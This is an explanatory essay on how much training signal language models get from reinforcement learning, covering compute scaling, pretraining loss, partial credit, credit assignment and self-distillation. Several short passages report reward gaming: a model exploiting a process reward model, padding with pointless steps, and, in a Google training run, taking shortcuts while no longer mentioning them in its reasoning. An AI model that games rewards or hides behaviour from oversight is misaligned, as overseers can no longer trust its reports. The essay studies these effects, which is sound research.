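| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, maths | 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours | S-curve with a ceiling |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, maths | About 50,000 problems | Power law in the error rate |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, maths with or without code | Fitted to 200 steps, tested to 350 | S-curve and straight line in log compute |
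| Zheng and colleagues | Small networks, two video games | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Straight line in log compute |

(A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor.) Khatri and colleagues use the formula

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is related to the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

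Their recipe had a B of about 2, so going from 20 to 80 per cent of the way between start and ceiling takes only four times as much compute. If Ord's line is the middle of an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, its B is about 0.3, and the same gain takes 10,000 times as much compute.

The two curves probably describe different things. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed, and the ceiling in their comparison of recipes was a 61 per cent pass rate, so the steep stretch covers at most 37 points. OpenAI's chart covers two generations of models and a 10,000-fold range of compute. It may combine several short, steep climbs, each made with better data or methods than the last. If so, the resources needed for progress depend mainly on what it takes to raise the ceiling, because more compute adds almost nothing once a run gets close to it.

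Some ways of raising the ceiling took little compute. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent under an earlier version of the recipe. A larger model passed the final performance of the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer episodes also raised the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues increased the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first, as expected if longer episodes need more compute for each gain, but reached a higher final performance.

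Tan and colleagues instead found that every tenfold increase in compute divides the error rate by a constant factor, as some of Patel's readers had expected. Cutting errors from 40 to 20 per cent therefore takes the same multiple of compute as cutting them from 20 to 10 per cent, though it gains twice as many percentage points. Larger models improved faster, but this advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. Reusing each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, so training needs fewer distinct problems. Training on maths barely helped with code or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

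A straight line on a chart like OpenAI's does little to show where the gains will end. Cheng and colleagues found that an S-curve and a straight line often fitted the first 200 steps equally well. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

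Whether each gain takes more compute than the last also depends on the score used. Zheng and colleagues rated their game players by Elo, the chess rating system, and counted the player with the higher score on the same level as the winner. Ratings rose by 224 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 241 in the other, so a player with ten times the training compute beats the other on roughly four levels out of five. These Elo gains were steady up to 10¹⁸ FLOP or more, whereas the average game score did not follow a predictable curve.

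None of the language models in these studies trained on tasks that last hours. The longest episodes were about 32,000 tokens, and Khatri and colleagues leave agents to future work. Their results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning has a fixed, very low rate of return, but they cannot show what happens to the slope when episodes reach a million tokens.

### Whether pretraining had stalled

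Ord's outlook for AI progress also assumed that pretraining had stopped delivering gains by 2025. If so, and if reinforcement learning gives poor returns, companies would gain little from more training compute.

OpenAI's chief scientist has since published the next-token loss of the company's base models on its own code, which the models had not seen in training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. In these fits, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

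overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was therefore 0.08. At the slow rate another step of that size takes more than three and a half years, and at the fast rate about six months.

So Ord was roughly right about OpenAI when he wrote, but wrong if he thought the stall was permanent. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) plausibly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the stall came from OpenAI's own difficulties rather than a limit of the method. However, METR plotted the loss against release dates, so the chart does not show how much compute each improvement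 took.

The slow years also provide a rough test of reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss measures only the base model. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies' scores kept rising at roughly the new rate. A single gain that took little compute would have produced a jump and then a return to the old rate, although steadily growing budgets could also have kept the faster rate going.

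Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. That figure covers everything that happens after pretraining, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of it.

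Better pretraining may reduce the compute that reinforcement learning needs for each gain. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess so that they could control both pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final performance well, and the slope of the reward curve rose about linearly with the number of pretraining tokens. If language models behave the same way, the slope that Ord measured is specific to the base models behind o1 and o3, and the much better base models of 2026 should gain more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

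## What partial credit and step-by-step signals recover

The cost formula B × L × c / H(p) assumes that an episode of L tokens ends in a single pass-or-fail verdict. Developers can improve on this in several ways, which people often conflate although they work quite differently.

A graded score, such as the number of stages an agent completed, adds information beyond a pass-or-fail verdict. Credit assignment, which means working out how each step of an episode contributed to its result, adds no information but lets a model learn more from the same verdict. Developers can also pick tasks that the model passes about half the time, which raises the information in each verdict toward its maximum of one bit.

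### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task has ten sequential steps, the model passes each with probability 0.8, and the attempt ends at the first failure. The model completes all ten steps in 10.7 per cent of attempts (0.8¹⁰), so a pass-or-fail verdict carries 0.49 bits of information by the entropy formula.

Now let the checker also report where the attempt stopped. Write q for the probability of passing a step. Every attempt reaches the first step, a fraction q of them reach the second, a fraction q² the third, and each step reached yields H(q) bits. The total is

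H(q) · (1 + q + q² + … + q⁹) = H(q) · (1 − q¹⁰) / (1 − q)

For q = 0.8 this is 0.72 × 4.46, or 3.2 bits.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of passing all ten | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from the stopping point | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.49 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 2.0 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 0.0006% | 0.00011 | 1.3 | 11,000 |

Partial credit helps most when success is rare. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step of a 10-step task, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and all 16 attempts in a group fail 98 per cent of the time. Partial credit still produces a gradient from such a group, because the attempts almost never all stop at the same step. On a 1,000-step task at 99 per cent reliability per step, a model succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The pass/fail result of each attempt then provides 0.0007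 bits of information on average, while the step where it stops provides 8 bits.

Partial credit does much less to offset the length of the episode. By Ord's count, pretraining on a million tokens provides about 3 million bits. For a million-token episode of the ten-step task, with a 0.8 chance of success at each step, that is 6 million times as much information as the pass/fail result provides and 930,000 times as much as the stopping point provides. With a 0.5 chance at each step, partial credit narrows the gap from 270 million times to 1.5 million times. It therefore removes most of the penalty for a low pass rate, which was Patel's addition, but leaves Ord's penalty for length almost unchanged.

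Independent checks provide more information. Ten independent tests, each with a pass probability of 0.8, give 7.2 bits. But tests of the same program tend to fail together, and closing a million-fold gap would take roughly a million independent tests per episode. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a graded reward, and the arithmetic supports his view for sequential tasks.

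Partial credit can also change which behaviour training favours. Suppose that on a ten-step task, one strategy always completes six steps and then gets stuck, while another completes all ten 30 per cent of the time and otherwise completes none. If the reward is the fraction of steps completed, the first strategy averages 0.6 and the second 0.3, so training favours the one that never finishes the task. A developer can guard against this by adding a large bonus for completing the whole task.

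### Value functions

A stopping point shows roughly where an attempt went wrong, but GRPO still spreads a single advantage over every token.

One remedy is a value function, V(s), which estimates the chance that the model will eventually succeed from state s. The credit for each step is the change in V that it causes. Suppose an agent starts a repair with a 30 per cent chance of success. It finds the faulty file, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. It then edits the wrong function, and the chance falls to 20 per cent. When it notices the mistake in the test output, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and finally it fixes the bug and passes. The credits are +0.3, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.5. They add up to 0.7, which is the advantage GRPO would have given each of the four steps if 30 per cent of the group had passed.

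In practice V is only an estimate, usually from a second neural network that trains alongside the model. PPO, the standard method before GRPO, therefore blends the changes over later steps:

advantage at step t = δ(t) + λ·δ(t+1) + λ²·δ(t+2) + …, where δ(t) = V(state after step t) − V(state before it)

The final result takes the place of V after the last step. With λ at 0, the credit is the immediate change in V, so any error in V directly affects the update. With λ at 1, the intermediate values of V cancel, and the credit is the final result minus V before the step. This credit depends less on V, but it also varies with the luck of every later step.

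Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and notes that it is hard to train a value network that reads thousands of tokens and returns one reliable number. Value networks have had mixed results. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list scores from earlier work for PPO, which trains a value network, and GRPO, which does not. The scores come from two common tests of agents, a text simulation of household chores called ALFWorld and a simulated online shop called WebShop. With a model of 7 billion parameters, PPO scored two or three points higher than GRPO on both tests, which is within the noise. With 1.5 billion parameters, PPO scored 54.4 per cent on ALFWorld and GRPO scored 72.8.

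None of this removes the limit on information. A value network learns from the outcomes of earlier episodes, so it can only pass on information that those episodes revealed. Better credit assignment reduces the noise that uniform credit creates by rewarding or blaming steps that made no difference. Zhang puts the signal-to-noise ratio for each action at roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but says elsewhere in the survey that no general multiplier of this kind exists. The second statement is safer because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions are related.

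### Process reward models

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution. Its scores can contain new information, depending on where its training labels come from. People can mark the steps as right or wrong, but this is expensive. The usual automatic method, which Zhang traces to a system called Math-Shepherd, has a language model finish the solution several times from each step. It marks the step as good if enough of those continuations reach the right answer.

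Labels of this kind come from running many more attempts. Running eight continuations from every step of a 100-step episode produces 800 continuations, which average about half the length of a full episode. At $8 for a million-token episode, labelling a single episode would cost about $3,200. Each continuation ends in its own verdict, and most of the extra information comes from these new verdicts, not from the original one. A later system, OmegaPRM, searches by repeated halving instead, so it needs to test only about seven places among 100 to find the first mistake.

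This is harder with agents, because to continue from the middle of a repair, the trainer has to rebuild the files, the running programs and everything else the agent had changed. AgentPRM, another system in Zhang's survey, avoids the restarts by training its scorer as a value function on ordinary episodes. Its developers report that it needs an eighth as many samples.

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but abandoned them. In its 2025 paper on R1, it reported three difficulties: defining a step in general reasoning is hard, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, and the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model. Retraining the reward model to counter this took more resources and complicated training. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers but not worth the extra resources in reinforcement learning. That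 judgement applied to maths and general reasoning in early 2025, and many newer methods try to assign credit to individual steps without a separate reward model.

### Credit in hindsight

Once an episode has ended, the trainer knows how it turned out and can look back. Hindsight credit assignment, an idea from 2019, compares how likely an action was at the time with how likely it is given that the episode succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

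P(action | state, success) / P(action | state) = P(success | state, action) / P(success | state)

If an agent tries a certain search query in 20 per cent of its episodes, but 60 per cent of its successful episodes include that query, then episodes with the query succeed three times as often as the average episode.

The logarithm of this ratio gives each step's credit in bits. In the repair example, the chance of success went from 30 per cent to 60, 20, 50 and finally 100. The base-2 logarithms of the successive ratios are 1, −1.58, 1.32 and 1, which add up to 1.74. This total equals −log₂ 0.3, the information in a pass when the pass rate is 30 per cent. Perfect credit assignment of this kind divides the bits in a verdict among the steps without adding any.

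The left-hand side is hard to estimate. HCAPO (Tan, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) uses the model itself to do it. The trainer puts the successful ending into the model's prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. It divides each probability by the average over the episode, limits extreme values, and multiplies by the reward. It then standardizes the result and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The extra pass takes 8.3 per cent of training time, since the model only has to reread the episode, not write a new one.

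HCAPO departs from the theoretical formula, which divides by the probability of the same action without the hint. HCAPO instead divides by the average for all the actions in the episode, so a routine action that was likely anyway can also score well. Because the reward for a failed episode is zero, every step in it gets the same score, and the method can't identify which step caused the failure.

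HCAPO did much better than GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent on WebShop. Agents also finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. But an older method, GiGPO, did almost as well. GiGPO finds points where several attempts in a group were in exactly the same state, and compares how they fared after taking different actions. HCAPO beat GiGPO by 0.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.0 on WebShop, and both margins are smaller than the spread between runs. The GiGPO and GRPO scores also come from an earlier paper, not from new runs.

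*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the right-hand side of the formula instead. It merges all the attempts in a group into one graph, in which identical states share a node, and calculates each node's chance of success by working backwards from the results. That chance is the average over the nodes that attempts moved to next, weighted by how often they did so, with a 5 per cent discount per step so that detours count against an action. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of the chance of success. Suppose four attempts pass through the same room, two go on to the kitchen and both succeed, and two go to the bedroom and one succeeds. Without the discount, the chance of success is 0.75 from the room, 1 from the kitchen and 0.5 from the bedroom, so the credit is 0.4 bits for going to the kitchen and −0.6 bits for going to the bedroom.

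The calculation takes a fraction of a second per update and needs only the verdicts GRPO already uses. On these short tasks, the method reached GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training steps.

| Method and source of the score | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in Tan, Yang and colleagues | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
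| GiGPO, in Tan, Yang and colleagues | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GRPO, in Zhu, Ren and colleagues | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO, in Zhu, Ren and colleagues | 89.5% | 93.8% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

The two sets of baselines don't agree. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO scores 66.1 per cent on WebShop in one paper and 75.4 in the other, and the higher figure is above HCAPO's. Because the baseline differs by nine points between papers, a gain of eight points over it is not strong evidence. The ALFWorld gains are larger and more consistent, and are probably real.

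*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which has more careful controls, mixes whole-episode credit with GiGPO's step-level credit and gives the step-level credit more weight where the model's response was more surprising than usual. With the smaller model on ALFWorld, whole-episode credit alone reached 85.9 per cent, step-level credit alone 84.6, the best fixed mixture 93.1 and the adaptive one 96.9. Shuffling the weights at random among the steps of each episode lowered the score to 88.5, so it matters which steps get the finer credit. Whole-episode credit also did far better here than GRPO does in the table, perhaps because these runs lasted up to 300 updates and the researchers reported the best checkpoint. Some of the advantage of finer credit may therefore come from faster early learning and shrink with longer training.

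### Five to thirty turns

Zhang finds that researchers have tested credit assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, where a turn is one response from the model and one reply from the environment. In these experiments, ALFWorld episodes stop after at most 50 steps and WebShop episodes after 15, and Zhang puts both at 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. Software agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Ord's higher estimate is based on million-token episodes, which are far longer than those tested.

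These methods could help more on long tasks, because giving every step equal credit works less well as episodes lengthen. But GiGPO and GraphHCA may help less, because they need several attempts to reach an identical state, which happens constantly in a simulated kitchen and hardly ever in a large codebase after 200 edits. When no two attempts reach the same state, GraphHCA's step-level term is zero and the method is equivalent to GRPO.

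*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its agents answer hard research questions by searching a large collection of documents. When an agent's context fills up, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied the important evidence. The trainer compares these citations with those from the other attempts in the group, counting two searches as the same if they returned much the same documents. A turn gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed attempt does. It gets no extra credit if both successful and failed attempts cite it, and a larger penalty if failed attempts cite it repeatedly and no successful attempt does.

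On BrowseComp-Plus, the resulting agents beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set has 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. Gains of nearly 5 points on two other research benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation.

Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, only ten give evidence from repeated training runs. Zhang also points out that nobody has systematically compared more attempts with crude credit against fewer attempts with fine credit on a fixed budget. Zhang guesses that fine credit works better on long tasks. The direction seems right to me, but a threefold saving, if it carried over, would be small beside a millionfold shortfall.

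### Choosing tasks with an uncertain result

If a model passes a task 1 per cent of the time, all 16 attempts in a group of 16 fail 85 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁶), and the whole group teaches nothing. At a 10 per cent pass rate the figure is 19 per cent. In general, a group of N attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − pᴺ − (1−p)ᴺ

Many training systems discard groups in which every attempt had the same result and draw new ones until the batch is full. This keeps the updates informative, but the discarded attempts still cost money to run.

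In the pass-rate control experiment of May 2026, described above, Zhu and colleagues instead changed the odds of success by restarting lopsided groups partway along a successful or failed attempt. This roughly halved the training time of the smaller of their two software-repair models. To restart an agent, the system reruns the saved commands to rebuild the files and the conversation. It leaves the replayed tokens out of the loss, so the model learns only from what it writes afterwards.

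The controller sets the length of the replayed part separately for each kind of group: those that passed one, two, six or seven times out of eight. When the average pass rate of the restarted attempts is more than 3 points from 50 per cent, the controller lengthens or shortens the replayed part by 5 per cent of the attempt. In a test on maths problems, replaying a fixed half left the hardest groups at a 36 per cent pass rate and the easiest at 65. The adaptive controller brought all four kinds to between 46 and 52 per cent, and training converged in 110 steps, compared with 131 when replaying a fixed half and 211 for ordinary training.

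However, tasks can average a 50 per cent pass rate while their individual rates vary widely. In the same maths run, 27 per cent of the restarted groups still passed every time or failed every time. Fewer than 1 per cent would have done so if each restarted task had a 50 per cent pass rate. So the controller often turned a task that was a little too hard into one that was much too easy, or the reverse, and a finer choice of restarting point might save more.

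The benefit was mostly speed. The smaller software model's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose only from 27.4 to 29.5 per cent. Choosing tasks with a 50 per cent pass rate maximizes the information in the next verdict, but those tasks may not be the ones that matter most. Zhu and colleagues say they don't offer this as the best curriculum overall. A developer who used only such tasks would never train the model on the ones it can't yet do.

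### Starting near the end

If a model has never succeeded at a task, it has no successful run to replay unless somebody supplies one. In a reverse curriculum, the model starts just before the end of the supplied run, practises until it finishes reliably, then starts a little earlier.

The ten-step task shows why this can work so well. With a 0.5 chance of success at each step, a model that starts from the beginning needs 1,024 attempts on average for its first success. If it starts at step ten, it needs two. Once it has mastered that step, it starts at step nine and again succeeds about half the time. Across all ten stages, it needs about 20 attempts to get its first success at each one, plus the practice to master each step. The number of attempts grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

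The saving relies on information from a successful run, which somebody had to produce. One such run of a task with a pass rate of 1 in 1,024 contains 10 bits about what succeeds, by the same count used for demonstrations.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method of this kind. A model trained only backwards along known solutions may do badly once it leaves them, so the method adds a forward stage, in which the model starts from the beginning and practises from states it reached on its own. The method also splits the credit at a point partway through the episode.

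Suppose eight attempts start from the same state and stop after a few steps, four at state X, three at Y and one at Z. The model then tries to finish twice from each of these states, and succeeds twice from X, once from Y and never from Z. The average success rate over the eight attempts is 0.69, so the opening steps that led to X get an advantage of 0.31, those that led to Y get −0.19, and those that led to Z get −0.69. The closing steps are compared only with others from the same state. From Y, the success gets +1 and the failure −1, while the finishes from X and Z get 0 because both tries from each state had the same result.

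On WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backward stage alone reached 68.8 per cent. Adding the forward stage raised that to 74.7 per cent, splitting the credit in the backward stage raised it to 76.6, and splitting it in both stages raised it to 80.2. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 82.6 per cent on WebShop and 96.1 per cent on ALFWorld. The stated uncertainties come from testing a single trained model three times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

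GraphHCA did about as well on the same tests without any reference solutions, which suggests that these tasks are too easy to show the benefit of a reverse curriculum. That benefit should appear when the model almost never succeeds from the start, but the method's requirements are also harder to meet then. Du and colleagues need a successful run for each training task and an environment that can restart partway through, and if every attempt to finish fails, both kinds of advantage are zero. A company may be able to buy recordings of people completing month-long projects, but it would be harder to restore a project to its state on day 19.

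### Wrong scores and gamed scores

A program that runs a test suite at the end of an episode is rarely wrong about whether the tests passed, but a scorer of intermediate steps is wrong much more often. If it scores 95 per cent of steps correctly, an episode of 100 steps contains five wrong scores on average, and fewer than one episode in a hundred has none. Random errors like these lose information but do little other harm. A label that is right 90 per cent of the time, on a step that is equally likely to be good or bad, still provides about half a bit of information.

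Consistent errors are worse than random ones, because the model learns them. In the Stanford project that rewarded each reasoning step, the model ended up writing more and more steps without ever giving an answer. Zhang describes a partial fix called PURE. Most systems add up a solution's step scores, so a model can raise the total with safe, pointless steps. PURE instead uses the lowest score among the steps still to come, so extra steps don't raise the value and good steps can't make up for a bad one.

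Letting the model judge its own steps also gives it a way to game the reward. Yin and colleagues observe that an agent rewarded for the turns it cites could simply cite all of them, so they check the citations against successes and failures in the group. An agent's judgment of its steps can also be wrong when it is honest. Zhang proves that if an agent's choices depended on something missing from the record, such as the hidden state of a server, the record may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. To find out, the trainer has to restore the earlier state and try the alternative.

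Scoring what a model writes can lead it to stop mentioning a behaviour without stopping it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Checks on the state of the work, such as whether a program compiles, avoid this problem, although a model can still learn to satisfy the check without doing the work.

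## What written feedback adds to pass or fail

A test suite usually prints which test failed and why, but policy-gradient training uses only the pass or fail result. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, from January 2026, argues that reinforcement learning is short of information mainly because developers reduce everything the environment returns to a single number. It proposes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which also trains on the written feedback.

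### How self-distillation works

SDPO relies on the fact that a model can often find its own mistake once it has read the error message. Each round has five steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at a question.
2. The environment runs each attempt and returns a message, such as "division by zero" with a line number and the input that caused it.
3. The trainer builds a new prompt from the question and the message. If another attempt in the group passed, the prompt includes it as a sample solution.
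4. The same model reads this prompt, followed by its original attempt, and computes a new probability for every token of that attempt. In this role it is the self-teacher. The model without the feedback is the student.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

The loss adds up the disagreement between the two over all positions t:

loss = Σ KL( P(· | question, tokens before t) ‖ P(· | question, feedback, tokens before t) )

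KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability) over the tokens the student might choose. It is zero when the student and teacher agree. The gradient has the form of a policy gradient in which each possible token has its own advantage, log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answers with range(1, n + 1), and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher then gives "+ 1" a much lower probability and changes the other tokens' probabilities little. If the probability of "+ 1" falls from 90 to 10 per cent, the token's advantage is log₂(0.1/0.9), or −3.2 bits. GRPO would give every token of the answer an equal negative advantage.

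The self-teacher only reprocesses the attempt, so the method adds little computation to a training step. The self-teacher's weights follow the student's slowly. When the two shared the same weights at every step, training eventually diverged.

### What the text contributed

The main test used 131 competition programming questions from LiveCodeBench v6 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 27.9 per cent before training. GRPO raised the score to 41.2 per cent and SDPO raised it to 48.8 per cent. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training used a random half of each question's tests and the final score used all of them, so these figures measure progress on questions the model had practised.

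A further comparison varied what the self-teacher saw.

| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt from the same group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

The model wrote the successful attempt itself, so the only outside information it adds is that it passed. The increase from 42.6 to 48.3 is therefore the best estimate of what the written feedback adds. Test output alone did no better than GRPO.

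The developers also averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that credit still depended on the feedback but no longer varied within an attempt. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than the full method. SDPO also worked without written feedback on science questions and tool use, where successful attempts served as feedback for failed ones. Its average accuracy was 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 for GRPO, and its answers were about a third as long, although GRPO did better on biology.

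Self-distillation needs a model that can interpret the feedback. SDPO outperformed GRPO by less with smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

Written feedback should matter most when a model almost never succeeds. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a verdict of "fail" provides 0.0014 bits, but an error message can be informative every time. The developers tested this on nine questions for which the original model had less than a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. They trained on one question at a time until the model solved it. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 42 per cent for repeated sampling and 36 per cent for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. SDPO also solved one question that neither of the other methods solved.

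SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22 per cent chance of success. Its average advantage was much smaller, at 1,739 attempts compared with 2,180 for repeated sampling, when unsolved runs are counted as 2,750 attempts. Still, a method that learns only from pass or fail would have had nothing to learn from before its first success.

### Learning from a stronger model

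If a stronger model exists, it can act as the teacher without seeing any feedback. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt, and the stronger model supplies its own probability for each token in it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) likens reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, and this method to having every move graded. The article cites results from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent on AIME 2024 with 17,920 GPU-hours, and distillation reached 74.4 per cent with 1,800.

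In a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines trained a base model on maths by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 updates to reach its final level, and the copy reached it through distillation in fewer than ten. Distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

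That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher by reinforcement learning. Training the teacher and then distilling it takes 1 or 2 per cent more compute than reinforcement learning alone. The student also converges on what the teacher does, so a company that already has the strongest model can't use distillation to improve it further. Distillation can still pass an ability on to smaller models with little compute, or combine several specialists in one model. Thinking Machines interprets reinforcement learning as spending most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and distillation as a shortcut once a model has found one. For a long task that no model can yet do, a company still needs the compute for that search.

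### The cap set by the feedback

Thinking Machines say that distillation teaches O(N) bits in an episode of N tokens, proportional to its length, while reinforcement learning teaches O(1), a fixed amount. O(N) is a reasonable upper limit with an outside teacher, which may have much information that the student lacks. In their own experiment, however, the teacher had learned its new skill from verdicts, so it could not pass on more information about the task than those verdicts had supplied, however many tokens it graded.

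In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same claim for a method with no outside teacher. Their model attempts a task, then uses the outcome to write itself two to five points of advice. It then re-scores new attempts with the advice in context. They count this as O(T) bits per episode, where T is the number of tokens.

The self-teacher does produce a target for every token, but it computes all of them from the attempt and the feedback. Let Y be the attempt, F the feedback, G the update, and R whatever the model does not yet know about the task. The data-processing inequality then gives, for a task the model solves by writing alone,

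I(G; R) ≤ I((Y, F); R) = I(F; R | Y) ≤ H(F | Y)

As with verdicts earlier, the attempt Y adds no information by itself. H(F | Y) is the information that the feedback F gives a reader who has already seen the attempt. A 200-token message, at about 3 bits per token, holds about 600 bits. The table applies this to a million-token episode, using the earlier estimate of $8 per episode.

| Feedback at the end of the episode | New bits, at most | Tokens generated per bit | Cost per bit |
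|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict at a 1 per cent pass rate | 0.08 | 12 million | $100 |
| Verdict at a 50 per cent pass rate | 1 | 1 million | $8 |
| Message of 200 tokens | 600 | 1,700 | 1.3 cents |
| Review of 5,000 tokens | 15,000 | 67 | 0.05 cents |

By Ord's count, pretraining on a million tokens provides 3 million bits. That is 5,000 times as much as the short message and 3 million times as much as a pass-or-fail verdict when the pass rate is 50 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the message closes a little under half of the gap between the verdict and pretraining.

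The message probably contains far fewer than 600 useful bits. Standard wording such as "division by zero" is easy to predict, and the digits of a failing test input are hard to predict but mostly arbitrary. If only 1 per cent of the bits helped with future tasks, the message would provide 6 useful bits, still about 74 times as much as the pass-or-fail verdict provides at a 1 per cent pass rate.

The cap does not rise with episode length unless the feedback gets longer too. A month-long project that ends in the same 200-token message still yields at most 600 bits from it, spread over 107 million tokens. An agent that gets a response to every command has a higher cap. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) uses those responses directly, without task rewards or an outside teacher. It re-scores the agent's actions based on what followed them and trains the model to predict the responses.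 The amount of new information could then grow with the number of steps, although the earlier experiments on predicting terminal output found little benefit from most of that output.

### What the model already knew

A model can improve by more than the new information would suggest, because hints help it apply knowledge it already has. In Liu and colleagues' maths experiments, the only outside signal is whether the answer was right, so the model's advice to itself adds at most one bit. The method still reached 73.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 68.0 for GRPO. (The starting model scores 60.0 in one of their tables and 45.0 in another, so the size of the overall improvement is uncertain.)

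Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether extra information in the teacher's prompt accounts for the student's gains. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on maths, using a frozen copy of each as its teacher. Some teachers' prompts included a full worked solution, while others contained only the problem. Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The largest gains came when the teacher used this mode and the student did not.

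With that arrangement, students did better when their teachers saw only the problem, without the worked solution. The lead was 15.2 points with the 4-billion-parameter model, 8.6 points with the 8-billion one, and 1.4 points with the smallest, which may be chance. The worked solution must have contained hundreds or thousands of bits, yet removing it improved the result. The students mostly learned to do, without thinking mode, what the same model could already do with it.

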